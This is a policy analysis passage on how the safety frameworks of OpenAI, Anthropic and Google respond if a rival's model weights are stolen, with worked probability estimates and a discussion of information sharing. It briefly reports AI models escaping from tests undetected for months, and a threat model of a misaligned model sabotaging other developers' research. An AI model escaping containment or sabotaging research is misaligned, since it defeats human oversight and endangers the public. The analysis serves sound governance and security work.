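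OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, comes closest to letting a developer adjust its safeguards after a rival's weights are stolen. One clause covers a rival that may "develop or release a system with High or Critical capability" without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. The public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system. Because the full clause also covers development, it could apply to a company that never released its model but guarded it too poorly to prevent a theft.

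OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". That would be easy if OpenAI compared itself with the thief, whose copy needn't have any safeguards, but harder if it compared itself with the victim, whose hosted models might still have strong filters.

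Critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). The clause may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). When OpenAI rated Astra on September 1, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that promise because, if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The current version, in force since July 8, 2026, makes some promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which can fully automate its research staff's work or dramatically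 speed up AI progress.

Anthropic promises that if it has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If a competitor stole the model, Anthropic would lose that lead, and the promise might no longer apply.

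Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' protections, and to delay its work until it does. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. A competitor whose weights had just been stolen could hardly show that, because Anthropic's standard includes preventing catastrophic harm through stolen weights. One company's loss could therefore release Anthropic from this promise too. Anthropic says in the policy that it would still strongly consider pausing when no promise requires it.

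Anthropic could also argue that its next model would add little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. That argument would be stronger if attackers had a stolen model. If the argument played a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve the risk report.

Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so the company could probably loosen its filters against hacking after a rival's weights are stolen without breaking any rule in the policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger thezvi (2026) calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats.

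The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a third-party guide to the framework, Google considers it vital for all frontier developers to "work collectively towards heightened security measures". This suggests that Google should tighten its security after a rival's weights are stolen, but the company would largely decide for itself what to do. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

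Relaxing safeguards for the general public would probably be a mistake while the thief kept the stolen weights private, because it would help many more attackers than the theft had. Relaxing them only for verified defenders is easier to justify.

Cost could push companies the other way. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that wanted to cut such costs might use the theft of a rival's weights as an excuse.

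### How likely a second theft becomes

A simple calculation shows how much one theft could matter to the rest. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a year. The 5% is invented, as is every other input here. The chance of at least one theft in the year is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

After the first theft, four developers still have weights that nobody has stolen. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights over the following year depends on how the first theft affects their risk:

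| Effect on each remaining developer | Yearly risk for each | Chance of another theft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk halves | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| No change | 5% | 18.5% |
| Risk doubles | 10% | 34.4% |
| Risk triples | 15% | 47.8% |

After one developer's weights are stolen, the risk of theft from other developers might fall, because a thief who already has the best model gains little from stealing a weaker one, and another break-in could expose the whole operation. But other states and criminal groups would still want a model of their own. Even the original thief might want a rival's model that is better at certain tasks, or a newer one once the stolen copy is outdated.

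The thief might also attack other developers for reasons unrelated to their weights. Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe includes undermining research at other large AI developers, according to thezvi. A state trying to slow a foreign competitor could use a stolen copy to attempt the same.

A public theft would also make other developers more alert. Some evidence for this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. It found similar incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught them. That criticism is fair, but the episode also shows that one company's disclosure can help another find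 incidents it had missed.

Some rivals have a further advantage if they have already used the stolen model to look for flaws in their own products, as Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing members had done with Mythos Preview. A thief who took that model later would have found fewer easy flaws in those products. Other developers that use the products would also have benefited if they installed the updates. OpenAI isn't among the named members, though it could have been one of the organizations that Anthropic didn't name.

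This advantage wouldn't help against a different model, such as Astra. Even against the same model it would be partial, because a new scan often finds flaws that earlier scans missed. Outsiders also can't tell how thoroughly Google or Microsoft scanned the internal systems that protect their weights.

A theft that becomes public quickly might not raise other developers' risk much, and could even lower it for a while. A secret theft is more dangerous because the attacker gets a better tool while the other developers have no reason to take extra precautions.

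### Why developers may spend too little on security

Kunreuther and Heal also showed how interdependence can weaken the incentive to invest in security. Suppose a developer's defensive edge is worth L, and without a strong security program it has a chance p of losing the edge through a theft of its own weights. There is also a chance Q that thefts from other developers destroy the edge. The program costs c and, for simplicity, prevents every theft from the developer that pays for it. It is then worth buying if

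c < p(1 − Q)L

The factor 1 − Q appears because protecting the developer's own weights can preserve its edge only if a rival's theft hasn't already destroyed it.

In the example with five developers, p is 5% and the edge is worth $10 billion to each. If the other four have strong security, Q is zero and the program is worth up to $500 million. If none of the four has strong security, and any theft destroys everyone's edge, Q is 18.5% and the program is worth about $407 million. A program that costs $450 million therefore makes sense for each developer only if enough of the others buy it too.

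All five developers would be much better off if they all paid for the program. Each would spend $450 million and avoid an expected loss of about $2.3 billion (22.6% of $10 billion). But no developer gains by being the first to pay for it.

The example exaggerates the problem. One theft wouldn't eliminate every developer's advantage, and companies have other reasons to protect their weights, such as keeping customers from switching to a cheap copy. With only one careless rival, the program's value would fall by just 5%, to $475 million. Most developers therefore have good reason to pay for basic security themselves. They have less incentive to pay for expensive protection against states, because much of the benefit may go to other companies.

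A rule that binds everyone would solve the problem, because no developer would have to take on the burden alone. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers need to show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for governments to require developers and companies that host models to secure the systems they control. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections is a voluntary version of the same idea, but it doesn't protect against a competitor that refuses to take part.

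### What developers tell each other

The main channel for sharing threat information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told a US House subcommittee in June that all six had joined a voluntary information-sharing agreement (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum shares some of this information publicly and the rest through a private channel.

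Other developers could learn through that channel how the thief got in, which model the thief took and which shared software needs urgent patches. But the Forum has only six members, and they don't include Mistral or any Chinese developer. A warning might also reach smaller developers late, although they may depend on it most.

Companies also exchange information outside the Forum. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says the company shared what it learned about attacks involving its models with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. Under these arrangements, the company that has the information decides what to share.

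No public commitment appears to require a leading developer to tell its rivals that someone has stolen its weights. Anthropic's policy contains no such promise, and the Forum's agreement is voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, has a section on reporting incidents outside the company. But a report to a regulator may not reach other developers in time for them to act on it.

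A victim would have reasons to delay disclosing the theft. An announcement could scare off customers and investors, and the thief would learn that the developer had found out. Investigators might want to watch an intruder before revealing what they know. Legal uncertainty may also cause delay. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control rules, and on when the public could see information they give to the government.

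A delay in warning the other developers could leave them at greater risk of theft. Suppose one theft doubles the yearly risk for each of the four remaining developers from 5% to 10%, and a warning brings it back to 5% for the rest of the year. With a warning after three months, the chance of another theft within the year is about 23%. With a warning after nine months, it is about 31%, not much lower than the 34.4% with no warning. These figures probably overstate the benefit of a late warning, because a thief who got into a second network before the warning might still be there afterward.
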